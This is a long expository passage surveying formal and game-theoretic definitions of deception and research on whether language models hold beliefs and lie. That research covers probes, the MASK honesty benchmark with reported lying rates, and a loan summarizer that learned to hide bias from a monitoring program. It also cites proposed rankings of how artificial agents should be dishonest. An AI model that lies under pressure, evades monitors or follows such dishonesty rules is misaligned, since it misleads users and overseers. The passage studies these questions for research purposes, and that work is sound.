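The arrow is harder to define correctly. In Sakama and colleagues' sketch, p ⇒ q holds if q is true in all the relevant worlds where p is true. This test covers only worlds where the sender lies. If you would believe that the rival shop was closed whatever the shopkeeper said, you would believe it in all those worlds, so p ⇒ q would hold even though her lie made no difference. To rule this out, we would also have to check worlds where she said something else.

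Chisholm and Feehan distinguished eight kinds of deception by combining two kinds of conduct with four effects. The deceiver either contributes to the effect (commission) or lets it happen (omission). The other person gains or keeps a false belief, or loses or fails to gain a true one. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) translates this scheme into a modal logic of action and belief.

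They conclude that reasoning about deception is nonmonotonic, which means that new information can overturn a valid conclusion. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, but a causal conclusion may not. For example, we might reasonably decide that the job applicant's silence led the employer to believe he had no criminal record, then change our minds on learning that the employer had already run a background check that wrongly came back clean.

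Epistemic causal logic, a more recent approach, represents the causal link as a relation between what a sender says at one moment and what a receiver believes at the next. It covers deception by lying, bluffing, telling the truth and omission, and treats the intention to deceive as a separate question. It also allows for indirect deception, in which false information passes from person to person. If someone had lied to Steffi about the philosophy talk, that person would have deceived Paul through her, even though she was honest.

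### Programs that plan their lies

Researchers have also written programs that choose what to say based on explicit beliefs. In 1991, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied negotiating agents. Sakama and colleagues summarize this work as showing how an agent can gain by lying when it makes a deal to plan cooperatively.

For example, two delivery robots might each need 10 hours to do their jobs alone, but only 12 hours in total to do both jobs together. They agree to share the saving of 8 hours equally, so each works for 6. If one robot falsely claims that it could do its own job alone in 6 hours, the saving appears to be only 4 hours, so that robot works for 4 hours and the other for 8.

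To lie like this, a program has to find a useful falsehood. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* treats the search as a form of abduction, which is reasoning backwards from a conclusion to facts that would explain it, as a doctor does from symptoms to a disease. A dishonest program can start from the conclusion the receiver is meant to reach and look for statements that would lead there, including ones it believes to be false. Sakama calls this deductive dishonesty. In abductive dishonesty, the program instead keeps the receiver from finding a correct explanation, as a driver might by wiping up an oil leak before the mechanic arrives.

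Both methods assume that the program knows what the receiver believes. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) allows for a deceiver that is unsure of the receiver's beliefs. It defines deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver believes is false, to achieve a further goal. In the paper's example, the deceiver, Donald, answers questions from an interrogator, Ivan.

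Suppose Donald wants Ivan to buy a product, and thinks that Ivan will buy it if he believes it is of high quality. Donald takes each possible answer in turn and imagines that Ivan believes it. He then works out what Ivan would conclude from it, given everything else he thinks Ivan believes. If Ivan would conclude what Donald wants, Donald estimates his chance of success:

chance of success = (estimate of Ivan's trust) × (confidence in his model of Ivan's beliefs)

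Donald's estimate of how much Ivan trusts him depends on how well he reads Ivan. If that estimate is 0.8 and Donald's confidence in his model is 0.9, the lie's chance of success is their product, 0.72. A "reckless" Donald lies if the chance is at least 0.25 and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75, so only the reckless Donald would lie here. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if it is at least 0.75. An Ivan who distrusts Donald believes the opposite of what he hears, like Crawford's Inverters.

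Sarkadi and colleagues do not model where the numbers for trust, skill and confidence come from. The probabilities affect only whether Donald speaks and whether Ivan accepts the answer. Once Ivan accepts it, he believes it completely.

Sakama and colleagues propose rules for how artificial agents should be dishonest. An agent should lie no more than it needs to, and should not lie at all if bullshit would achieve the same goal. Withholding information is better than either, and a half-truth is best. If agents followed this ranking, we could perhaps still trust an agent not to lie after catching it in a half-truth. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking ignores what is at stake. Under these rules, using a half-truth about one's finances to mislead someone into marriage is better than lying about the stove to get rid of a salesperson.

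### Perfect reasoners

In these possible-worlds logics, agents believe everything that follows from what they believe. If p is true in every world Bob considers possible, so is anything p implies. An agent that learned the rules of chess would immediately know whether White can force a win. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and Sakama and colleagues name it as an important limitation of their work.

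In their logic, communicating a statement likewise means communicating everything it implies, which is awkward for a theory of dishonesty. A lender who tells a borrower that the interest rate is 3% a month also communicates that the yearly rate is about 43%. The lender therefore doesn't count as withholding the yearly rate, even if it chose the monthly figure because few borrowers would do the calculation.

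Many real deceptions depend on such failures of reasoning. Sakama and colleagues describe Micah Clark's "lying machine", which constructs arguments that exploit known errors in human reasoning. In tests it reliably deceived ordinary people, though a perfect reasoner would have seen that the arguments were invalid.

Fowler and colleagues avoid logical omniscience by not using possible worlds. They use the cognitive event calculus, in which an agent gains a belief only by applying an explicit rule of inference, and makes each inference at a particular time. They apply it to a robot that guards a university laboratory and has orders to avoid conflict. A student who wants to steal something asks to be let in, claiming to be a friend of someone who works there. The robot says it no longer has the key, so that the student will leave after concluding that the robot can't help.

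A drawback is that someone has to write down every rule by which the agents reason. Fowler and colleagues also assume that the receiver accepts anything consistent with its beliefs, and they class a refusal to do so as irrational. By that standard, a student who suspected the robot of lying about the key would be irrational, and so would a robot that doubted the student's story.

### All-or-nothing belief

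A world is either among those Bob considers possible or not, so he can believe p, believe ¬p or have no opinion, but he can't think p is probably true. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues show how much is lost by leaving out degrees of belief when they analyse one game both logically and mathematically.

The game is a version of Liar's Dice with a coin. Alice and Bob each stake one euro, and Alice tosses the coin and looks at it. If she announces tails, she loses her stake. If she announces heads, she adds a euro, and Bob must either give up his stake or add a euro and challenge her. When he challenges, Alice wins if the coin shows heads, and otherwise Bob wins.

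In equilibrium, Alice announces heads every time she has heads and a third of the time when she has tails. Bob challenges two thirds of these announcements. Alice wins a third of a euro per round on average. If she never lied and Bob knew it, he would give up whenever she announced heads, and she would only break even.

In the logical analysis, Alice's announcement misleads nobody because it does not change Bob's beliefs. He knows that she may say "heads" either way, so he considers both worlds possible before and after she speaks. But over the 600 rounds in the calculation, Alice announces heads 300 times when it is true and 100 times when it is false, so Bob should raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4 after hearing "heads". When the coin shows tails, this moves him away from the truth. Sobel would count the false announcement as deceptive, because announcing tails would have made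 Bob certain of the true result.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say their logical analysis "is still too crude" and suggest adding probabilities to both beliefs and announcements. This would let the logic represent Bob's shift to 3/4. But the theorist would still have to supply the probability that Alice lies, since the logic does not derive it.

The logic currently covers receivers who believe every statement and receivers who learn nothing from any statement. Much ordinary deception involves people between these extremes, who give some weight to what they hear without being sure of it.

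### Messages and intentions

All these definitions need a statement p that the sender communicates. Sakama and colleagues allow any method by which one agent informs another, not only words. But a theorist applying their formulas to the war game first has to decide what a sender communicates by defending. The obvious candidate is "I am strong", but the statement could also be "I am defending", which would be true whatever the sender's strength. Sobel needed accepted meanings only to define lies, while the logicians also need a communicated statement to define deception by lying or half-truth.

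Van Ditmarsch's partial answer is that even doing nothing can be a lie if everyone knows a rule about who should act when. If a teacher asks all children with muddy foreheads to step forward, a child who knows that she is muddy and stays where she is has told the others that she isn't. Staying still can be a lie here because the rule gives each action a meaning. The war game has no such rule, although one might develop if the players' behaviour were regular enough.

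Sakama and colleagues treat intention as one more operator with its own set of worlds. Their axioms ensure that agents know what they intend, never intend a contradiction, and intend to communicate whatever they communicate. The axioms also imply, less plausibly, that every agent intends every logical truth. But they do not settle which facts about an agent make it true that it intends Bob to believe p, so the theorist has to write the intention into the model.

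Van Ditmarsch sets intention aside, and compares this to the way theories of belief revision leave out how a piece of information came to be acceptable. This simplifies the logic, and is reasonable if we only want to know what the receiver will believe. But it means that actors and people telling jokes are lying when they say things they believe to be false, even though they don't intend anyone to believe them.

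In a program like Donald, the intention is easier to find. It has a stored goal, predicts what Ivan will conclude from each answer, and picks an answer because the prediction matches the goal. Anyone who can read the code can check this. Sarkadi and colleagues hold that deception requires such a model of the other agent's mind. If Donald had no model of Ivan and Ivan came to believe something false, they would not call it deception, because the result might come from "some random action". But the simulated capuchin's false alarms are not random, even though it also has no model of the receiver's mind.

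## Which assumptions of the game-theoretic definitions fail when the players learn?

Game theorists usually study players who already know how to play, and take the policies, states and payoffs as given when they judge whether one player deceives another. While players are still learning, their policies change, their beliefs lag behind those changes, and there may be no list of states or payoffs to start from.

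### Learning from samples

Suppose that in the war game the sender is weak 60% of the time instead of 10%. For 100 rounds it plays honestly, defending in the 40 rounds when it is strong and retreating in the 60 when it is weak. Then it starts defending every round. Under the new policy, a sender that defends has only a 40% chance of being strong, so the receiver should attack.

A learning receiver doesn't know the new policy. It has a record of past rounds, and it can work out from its own payoff which kind of defender it faced in each. So far the record contains 40 strong defenders and no weak ones. Every ten further rounds add four strong defenders and six weak ones, so the receiver spares every defender until the weak ones catch up after 200 more rounds, when there are 120 of each.

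Sobel's definition covers this case because it also applies outside equilibrium. The stricter standard of Kartik and his colleagues rules out false beliefs in equilibrium, but a learning receiver holds a false belief as soon as the sender changes its policy. A sender can therefore deceive a learner even by their standard.

Players with records of past play can still do without much other knowledge. In Jehiel's model, they need to know only their own payoffs, the rules of the game, how common each type of player is, and the average behaviour in each of their analogy classes. Bayesian persuasion assumes more, because the sender publicly commits to a rule for disclosing information and the receiver knows that rule. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes long repetition as a substitute for this commitment, since each side learns the other's policy through play.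 This works only if the sender keeps to one policy long enough for the receiver to learn it.

### Play that never settles

This version of the war game has an equilibrium in which a weak sender defends two thirds of the time and the receiver attacks half of all defenders. Learners may never reach it. Suppose that the two players train in turns, and that each learns the best response to the other's latest policy:

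1. The sender is honest, so the receiver learns to spare defenders.
2. The sender learns to defend when it is weak.
3. The receiver learns to attack defenders.
4. The sender learns to retreat when it is weak, and the cycle starts again.

If engineers stop training after step 2, they get a sender that exploits a trusting receiver, but if they stop after step 4, they get an honest sender and a suspicious receiver. Any verdict about deception therefore applies to one stage of training, and the next stage may reverse it.

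The guarantees that learning provides depend on the algorithm. An algorithm's regret is the payoff it missed by not playing the best single action throughout, and a no-regret algorithm keeps this small relative to the number of rounds. When every player in a zero-sum game uses a no-regret algorithm, the players' average behaviour over time converges to an ordinary equilibrium. In other games, it converges only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition under which no player would have gained by always playing one fixed action. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) summarizes both results.

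An average may not describe the players at any particular time. If the sender in the cycle is honest in half of all rounds and always defends in the other half, the average probability that a defender is strong is 0.57, but the correct probability in any given round is either 1 or 0.4. A theorist who applied Sobel's definition to the average would use a posterior that was never correct.

### Equilibrium as the end point of learning

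Theorists can reasonably reply that players need not work out an equilibrium in advance, because they could reach it by correcting their mistakes as evidence accumulates. Jehiel cites a model by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in which play converges to a Nash equilibrium even though the players know nothing about each other's preferences.

Jehiel gives his own equilibrium a similar basis. New people keep arriving to play the game, and each plays only once. Before playing, they learn how often earlier players took each action, averaged over each analogy class. They respond as well as they can to these averages, and their own actions join the record. Jehiel shows that the steady states of this process are the analogy-based expectation equilibria, which is why the employer's mistake about workers on probation can last.

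Learning would stop at a steady state, but learners may never reach one. Jehiel leaves open when this process converges. In earlier work on a different concept, he proved convergence for players who look only a few moves ahead.

Language models raise a more basic problem. Li and colleagues note that if a strategy is a setting of a model's weights, theory does not guarantee that a Nash equilibrium exists. They therefore keep the weights fixed and let each player choose among prompts. Their program finds an equilibrium for a short list of prompts, searches for new prompts that would do better against it, adds these to the list and repeats. They prove that this procedure converges to an equilibrium, but the proof does not cover players whose weights keep changing.

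### Responses that training never shaped

In the original war game, where 90% of senders are strong, a receiver trained with a sender that always defends never sees a retreat during training. It will still respond if it sees one later, but its response may depend only on how training began or on what it learned from other signals.

Learning algorithms often reduce the problem by occasionally trying actions at random, which is called exploration. Jehiel uses Reinhard Selten's theoretical version of this, in which players take every available action with at least a tiny probability. The theorist then lets that probability shrink to zero.

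With exploration, retreats occur and we can count them, so we don't have to guess what a retreat would mean. Suppose senders retreat at random in 1% of rounds, whatever their strength. In 10,000 rounds, strong senders retreat 90 times and weak ones 10 times, so the receiver should spare a sender that retreats. But then a weak sender does better by retreating than by always defending. The players are in equilibrium again when weak senders retreat 9% of the time, so that each type retreats 90 times, and the receiver attacks half of all retreating senders. As exploration decreases, this equilibrium approaches the one in which everyone defends.

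The other equilibrium, in which everyone retreats, does not survive. Random defences would come from 90 strong senders and 10 weak ones, so the receiver would learn to spare defenders, and strong senders would start to defend on purpose. Cho and Kreps rejected this equilibrium by arguing about what a receiver ought to think, whereas here the receiver reaches the same conclusion by observing how often defenders are strong. This result depends on how often each type explores. If weak senders explored more than nine times as often as strong ones, most defenders would be weak and the equilibrium would survive.

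Sobel's definition requires the receiver's beliefs after such signals. Exploration can produce these beliefs, but engineers often reduce exploration as training goes on. The receiver's beliefs about retreats may then date from when the sender had a different policy.

### Codes without accepted meanings

When Skyrms's urn learners develop a code in the simplest game, nothing favours one code over the other, so about half of all pairs use signal A for state 1 and the rest use it for state 2. If we pair a sender from the first group with a receiver from the second, the receiver will be wrong every time, although nobody has lied.

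Sobel's definition of lying and Crawford's model both need accepted meanings, so they do not apply to such learners at first. Once a pair has settled on a code, an observer could derive meanings from it, as Skyrms and Barrett do. But if the sender then starts using A in a new state, this could be a lie or the beginning of a new code. This problem does not arise for Sobel's definition of deception, which does not use accepted meanings.

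Unlike urn learners, language models learn from human text, in which words already have accepted meanings. In one of Li and colleagues' games, one model plays a professor who writes a recommendation letter, and another plays the recruiter who reads it. If the professor writes that a failing student got top marks, that is a lie in the ordinary sense, however the recruiter interprets it.

### Games that nobody has written down

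The recommendation letter also shows how hard it can be to list the states. In the textbook version, the student is either weak or strong, but in Li and colleagues' version the professor starts from a written description, which could vary in endless ways. Sobel's formula requires a probability for each state, so the theorist has to decide which differences between students matter. As with the firefly's flash, dividing the states differently can change whether a letter counts as deceptive.

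Players can also learn without knowing the payoffs, and a rival can then distort the game they think they are in. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two firms. Firm 1 sells 100 − 5 × (its price − firm 2's price) units, firm 2 sells the rest of the 100, and each unit costs 30 to make. The firms do not know these formulas, so each repeatedly raises and lowers its price slightly and checks whether its profit rises or falls as its price rises. They vary their prices at different frequencies so that neither firm mistakes the effect of the other's price changes for the effect of its own.

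Now suppose that firm 2 discovers firm 1's frequency and adds half of firm 1's wobble to its own price. When firm 1's wobble raises its price by 1, firm 2's price rises by 0.5, so firm 1 loses 2.5 sales instead of 5. Firm 1 responds as if customers cared less about price than they do, and charges more. Tang and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| Share of the wobble copied | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
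|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.79 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

Tang and colleagues say that firm 2 induces a false belief in firm 1. When both firms profit, as they do whenever the copied share is between 0 and 0.75, they call the deception benevolent. (Customers, of course, pay more.)

When firm 2 copies half the wobble, firm 1 estimates that charging 1 more would lose it 2.5 sales, and it is not obvious that this estimate is false. If firm 2's price stayed the same, firm 1 would lose 5 sales. But if firm 1 raised its price for good, firm 2's best response would be to raise its own price by half as much, and firm 1 would lose 2.5. The estimate is wrong about how customers respond but right about the effect of a lasting price rise, which is why firm 1's profit is highest at this point. When firm 2 copies 0.79 of the wobble,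 firm 1 expects to lose only about one sale, which is wrong in both senses.

Firm 1's distorted view of the market, unlike the false game in a hypergame, follows from the learning rule and from how much firm 2 copies. Sobel's assumption that the sender knows the state also fails, because firm 2 doesn't need to know the true demand.

Later work shows that the deceiver needs less information. In *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025), players explore at random, and the deceiver has to measure the victim's exploration as it happens. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that a noisy signal correlated with that exploration is enough. In its example, two players divide their demand between two shared resources, and the deceiver picks up the signal only 75% of the time, but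 its cost still falls by about 1.15. The victim can restore the ordinary equilibrium by drawing a new random step after the leak, or by secretly reversing the old one half the time.

These papers also prove different things about convergence. The 2024 and 2025 proofs cover learners that start close enough to the distorted equilibrium. The 2026 proof covers any permitted starting point and gives a rate of convergence, but only for games with a strong stability property that guarantees a single equilibrium. The deception must also not be strong enough to destroy this stability.

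### Acting now to change what the opponent learns

Firm 2 distorts firm 1's evidence while firm 1 collects it. A player can also give an opponent accurate evidence and then make it obsolete. Deng and colleagues study this in games between a learner and an optimizer, who knows how the learner learns. The table is based on their example and gives the optimizer's payoff first:

| Optimizer | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
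|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that the optimizer announces a policy and keeps to it, and the learner responds optimally. The highest average payoff the optimizer can get this way is called its Stackelberg value. Here it is 0, because the learner switches to Mid if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time.

Now suppose that the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Many standard learning algorithms do roughly this. Over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer can exploit it as follows:

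- **Rounds 1 to 500:** The optimizer plays Top. Left looks best, so the learner plays it, and the optimizer gets nothing. By round 500, the learner's running totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right.
- **Rounds 501 to 550:** The optimizer switches to Bottom. Left's total falls by 1 a round until it reaches 0.
- **Rounds 551 to 1,000:** Right now looks best. Mid would earn the learner 1 in every round, but its total is still recovering from −500. The learner plays Right, and the optimizer gets 2 a round.

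The optimizer ends with 900, an average of 0.9 a round. Deng and colleagues shrink the learner's payoff of 0.1 as the game gets longer, and the optimizer's average then approaches 1.

The learner ends with 0, and no single action would have earned it more over the whole game, so its regret is zero. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Mid would have earned it 450. Some algorithms avoid this kind of loss by checking, for each action they have used, whether another would have done better in the same rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against such algorithms in the long run. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a zero-sum game.

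The static definitions do not fit this case well. There is no hidden state, and by playing Top the optimizer does not misrepresent anything about the current round. The learner is wrong about the optimizer's next move. We could treat the optimizer's plan as the state, but applying Sobel's definition would then require the learner to have beliefs about possible plans, and this learner has only three running totals.

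Ettinger and Jehiel's approach fits better, because the learner lumps early and late rounds together and the optimizer exploits the average. But in Jehiel's account of learning, everyone plays once, so nobody can gain by shaping the record for later use. The optimizer can gain this way because it will still be playing when the learner acts on that record.

In zero-sum games, the optimizer can still make smaller gains. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards the side where a kicker has shot more often. If one extra shot to the left raises the goalkeeper's chance of diving left from 50% to 51%, a kicker who alternates left and right gains one percentage point on every second kick, or about 50 goals in 10,000 kicks. This works because the goalkeeper only counts the shots to each side and so misses the alternation, which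 a person would soon notice.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that errors in the learner's information do not protect it on their own, even if the optimizer never observes them. With a common learning rate that falls over time, and under conditions on the game and the errors, the optimizer's gain can still grow with the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many kicks, the gain would be roughly ten times as large. But the optimizer has to keep adjusting its play. Under similar conditions, a fixed strategy's gain stays bounded no matter how long the game lasts.

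### What each definition can do without

Almost none of the definitions strictly requires equilibrium. They differ more in what else they need:

| Definition | Can do without | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's lying | equilibrium, the receiver's beliefs | accepted meanings, a list of states |
| Sobel's deception | equilibrium, accepted meanings | the receiver's belief after every available signal, a list of states |
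| Kartik and colleagues' deception | equilibrium | a definite current policy that the receiver's belief can get wrong |
| Crawford's model | correct beliefs in all players | literal meanings, known shares of each kind of player |
| Ettinger and Jehiel's deception | accepted meanings, knowledge of others' payoffs | stable averages, a known grouping of situations |
| hypergames | agreement about the game | a complete perceived game for each player |

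Engineers can supply some of what the last column lists by making senders explore, freezing a policy before testing it, or recording which past rounds a learner has pooled.

The receiver's beliefs are harder to supply, but a simple learner may store a number that can stand in for them. Suppose the receiver in the war game keeps a running average of what it earned by sparing defenders. Sparing a strong defender earns 1 and sparing a weak one earns 0, so the average is also the share of spared defenders that were strong. We can use it as a posterior in Sobel's formula, even though the receiver stores it only as a forecast of its own reward. We can't do this if the receiver stores only its probability of attacking.

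## What would count as a belief or an intention of a trained model?

Suppose a zoo's ticket-selling chatbot tells a customer that the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Under Sakama and colleagues' definition, this is a lie if the chatbot made the claim, believed it was false and intended the customer to believe it. The first condition can be checked in the transcript. Logicians write the belief and the intention into their models, but training gave this chatbot only weights. Applying the other two conditions therefore requires deciding which facts about the chatbot's weights or behaviour would satisfy them.

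Deciding what counts as a belief or an intention is separate from working out how to detect one. People who define belief differently can accept the same test as evidence for one, and agreeing on a definition doesn't guarantee a reliable test.

### What a belief might be

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. If we know any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can guess the third. A zoo chatbot that wants to sell tickets and believes mammoths are extinct should mention mammoths to customers but leave them out of the keepers' feeding schedule. If it does both, we have good reason to say that it lied to the customers, whatever is going on inside it.

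On another view, a belief is an internal representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to determine what it writes. By this standard, the chatbot lied only if something inside it marked the claim about mammoths as false.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require such a mechanism. They look inside the model mainly for practical reasons. To learn whether a person thinks one event is more likely than another, we can ask them to choose one and give them a dollar if it happens. A language model can't collect the dollar, and the offer may not influence its choice. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which they can't do with a brain.

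The two views lead to different conclusions about a system that stores a reply to every possible question. Smith and colleagues take this thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block. The system's replies might look like skilled deception, although nothing inside it marks any of them as false. No real computer could hold such a table, but Smith and colleagues also give a more realistic case. A chess program may often make discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. It may find each of them by searching through possible moves, with no component that represents discovered attacks. If a language model's lies came about in a similar way, the model could be a deceiver on the first view without having any internal state that a detector could pick up.

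Some researchers think language models have neither beliefs nor intentions. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts which words come next. Other sceptics, such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, doubt that a system trained on text can mean anything by its words or connect them to the things they stand for.

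Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because this helped them do so. Similarly, a model might represent what is true because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to finding none. They also set aside the doubts about meaning as a separate issue.

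*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a more direct argument that language models have beliefs. They can say what the capital of France is, so we naturally take them to know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic would reject the step from saying to knowing. The paper also holds that a belief is defective if it is false, which is a harder condition to meet. An internal state that tracks what people usually write next does not obviously meet it, because where people usually repeat a myth, the state is working correctly when it predicts the myth.

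If the sceptics are right, no language model has ever deceived anyone in the traditional sense, although the zoo may have deceived its customer by using one. A functional definition would still be available. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) adopt one in their survey of the field, *AI Deception*, to avoid attributing intentions to models. But one of their conditions compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so a sceptic could not use their definition unchanged.

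### Looking inside the network

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that receives some of these activations, but not the sentence, and is meant to predict whether the model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

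Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were very accurate on sentences of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy fell even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had found something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

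Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels and looks for an internal pattern that is coherent in the way beliefs should be, for example by treating a claim and its negation as opposites. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. They explain that coherence cannot be enough because "most people in the West believe this" and "this is true and easy to check online" follow much the same logical pattern as "this is true".

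Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal representation. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | It marks claims correctly where the model should know the answer. | Probes do well on narrow sets of sentences. |
| coherence | It gives matching verdicts on rephrased and logically related claims. | Negations defeated the early probes. |
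| uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject. | Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth looks different inside the model for positive and negative sentences about cities. |
| use | The model relies on it when deciding what to write. | Researchers can alter it and see whether the answers get worse, but have no comprehensive tests. |

To test whether a model uses an internal state, we might ask it to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out into the rain. If it normally picks the umbrella, but picks the newspaper once we push its internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false", it was probably relying on that state.

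Uniformity matters most when researchers use a probe to catch lies. They can check its accuracy only on settled facts, but they want to use it where they don't know the answer. This works only if the model represents truth the same way in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the finding about cities as weak evidence against uniformity that better methods might overturn.

A probe that met all four standards could show that the chatbot believed mammoths were extinct, but it would not show what the chatbot was trying to do. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accurate beliefs help a model trying to deceive as much as one trying to inform.

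### Asking with and without pressure

Another approach is to ask a model the same question in different circumstances. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, adopt the traditional definition of lying, including the intention to be believed. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A test runs as follows:

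1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false.
2. Without that pressure, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model works out what each answer asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

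This separates lies from mistakes. A model that thinks the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is wrong but honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Ten leading models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a researcher's preview of a replication, reports that most of seven newer models fit this pattern, but two were much more honest than it predicts.

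On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, scores ranged from about 42 to 96 in October 2026. Two models from 2025 were near opposite ends of that range, with the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3 and Mistral Medium 3 at 42.6. The score is the percentage of examples in which a model does not lie, so examples in which it evades the question or has no consistent belief also count toward the score. A model that lies in 40% of examples, evades or has no consistent belief in 30%, and tells the truth in 30% would score 60.

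MASK tests only part of its own definition of lying. MASK reports that it builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not check for it. In 27% of the leaderboard's examples, it does not check the model's belief either, because the prompt states the fact and MASK assumes that the model accepts it.

Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o about its answers afterwards, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases, which is good evidence that GPT-4o could tell which of its statements were false. But it could have known this without lying, just as an actor playing a murderer knows he hasn't killed anyone but isn't lying on stage.

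### Lies, reflexes and role-play

Researchers keep building lie detectors for models. The research group EleutherAI, for example, competed against 18 other teams to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. To test a detector, we need examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that we don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

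A learned habit can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, has misled its owner. It may have been trying to make the owner believe it needed to go, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

The same doubt arises about a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. A harder case is a model that learned to summarize loan applications while a monitoring program penalized it for mentioning nationality. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, so it came to describe the other applicants more critically. The model might have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely acquired a reflex.

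Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one MASK example, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. There has been one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro assures the President that everything is secure, and also describes how it snaps to attention and keeps its face a mask of calm. MASK would label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably writing fiction.

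Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use. Most judged them much less plausible than prompts from real users, and the larger, newer models generally judged them least plausible. When asked who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have prompted the suspicion, so these answers don't prove that the models were suspicious while playing their roles.

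A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. An instruction to stop role-playing nearly always made models drop the characters in MASK, but not this claim. The claim was not as persistent when Gemini was told to *pretend* to be Qwen. So when Gemini says it is Qwen after being told so, it may be sincere but mistaken. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid changing the model's beliefs by leaving out prompts that offer it new evidence. But comparing answers from two conversations assumes that the model holds the same belief in both, and language models' beliefs depend on context much more than people's do.

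How researchers treat role-play can greatly affect deception scores. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measures deception by the rate of lying on MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* no longer count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it, and they report dishonesty rates of 0.67% and 1.90%. According to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an earlier model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9% before this change, and xAI's own limit was 50%. These are different models, and xAI has also trained models to be more honest, so we can't say how much of the fall comes from the new rule. The rule is reasonable in principle, but someone still has to decide when a model is obviously role-playing.

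Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to look only for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. We would not have to prove intent, but we would still have to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction.

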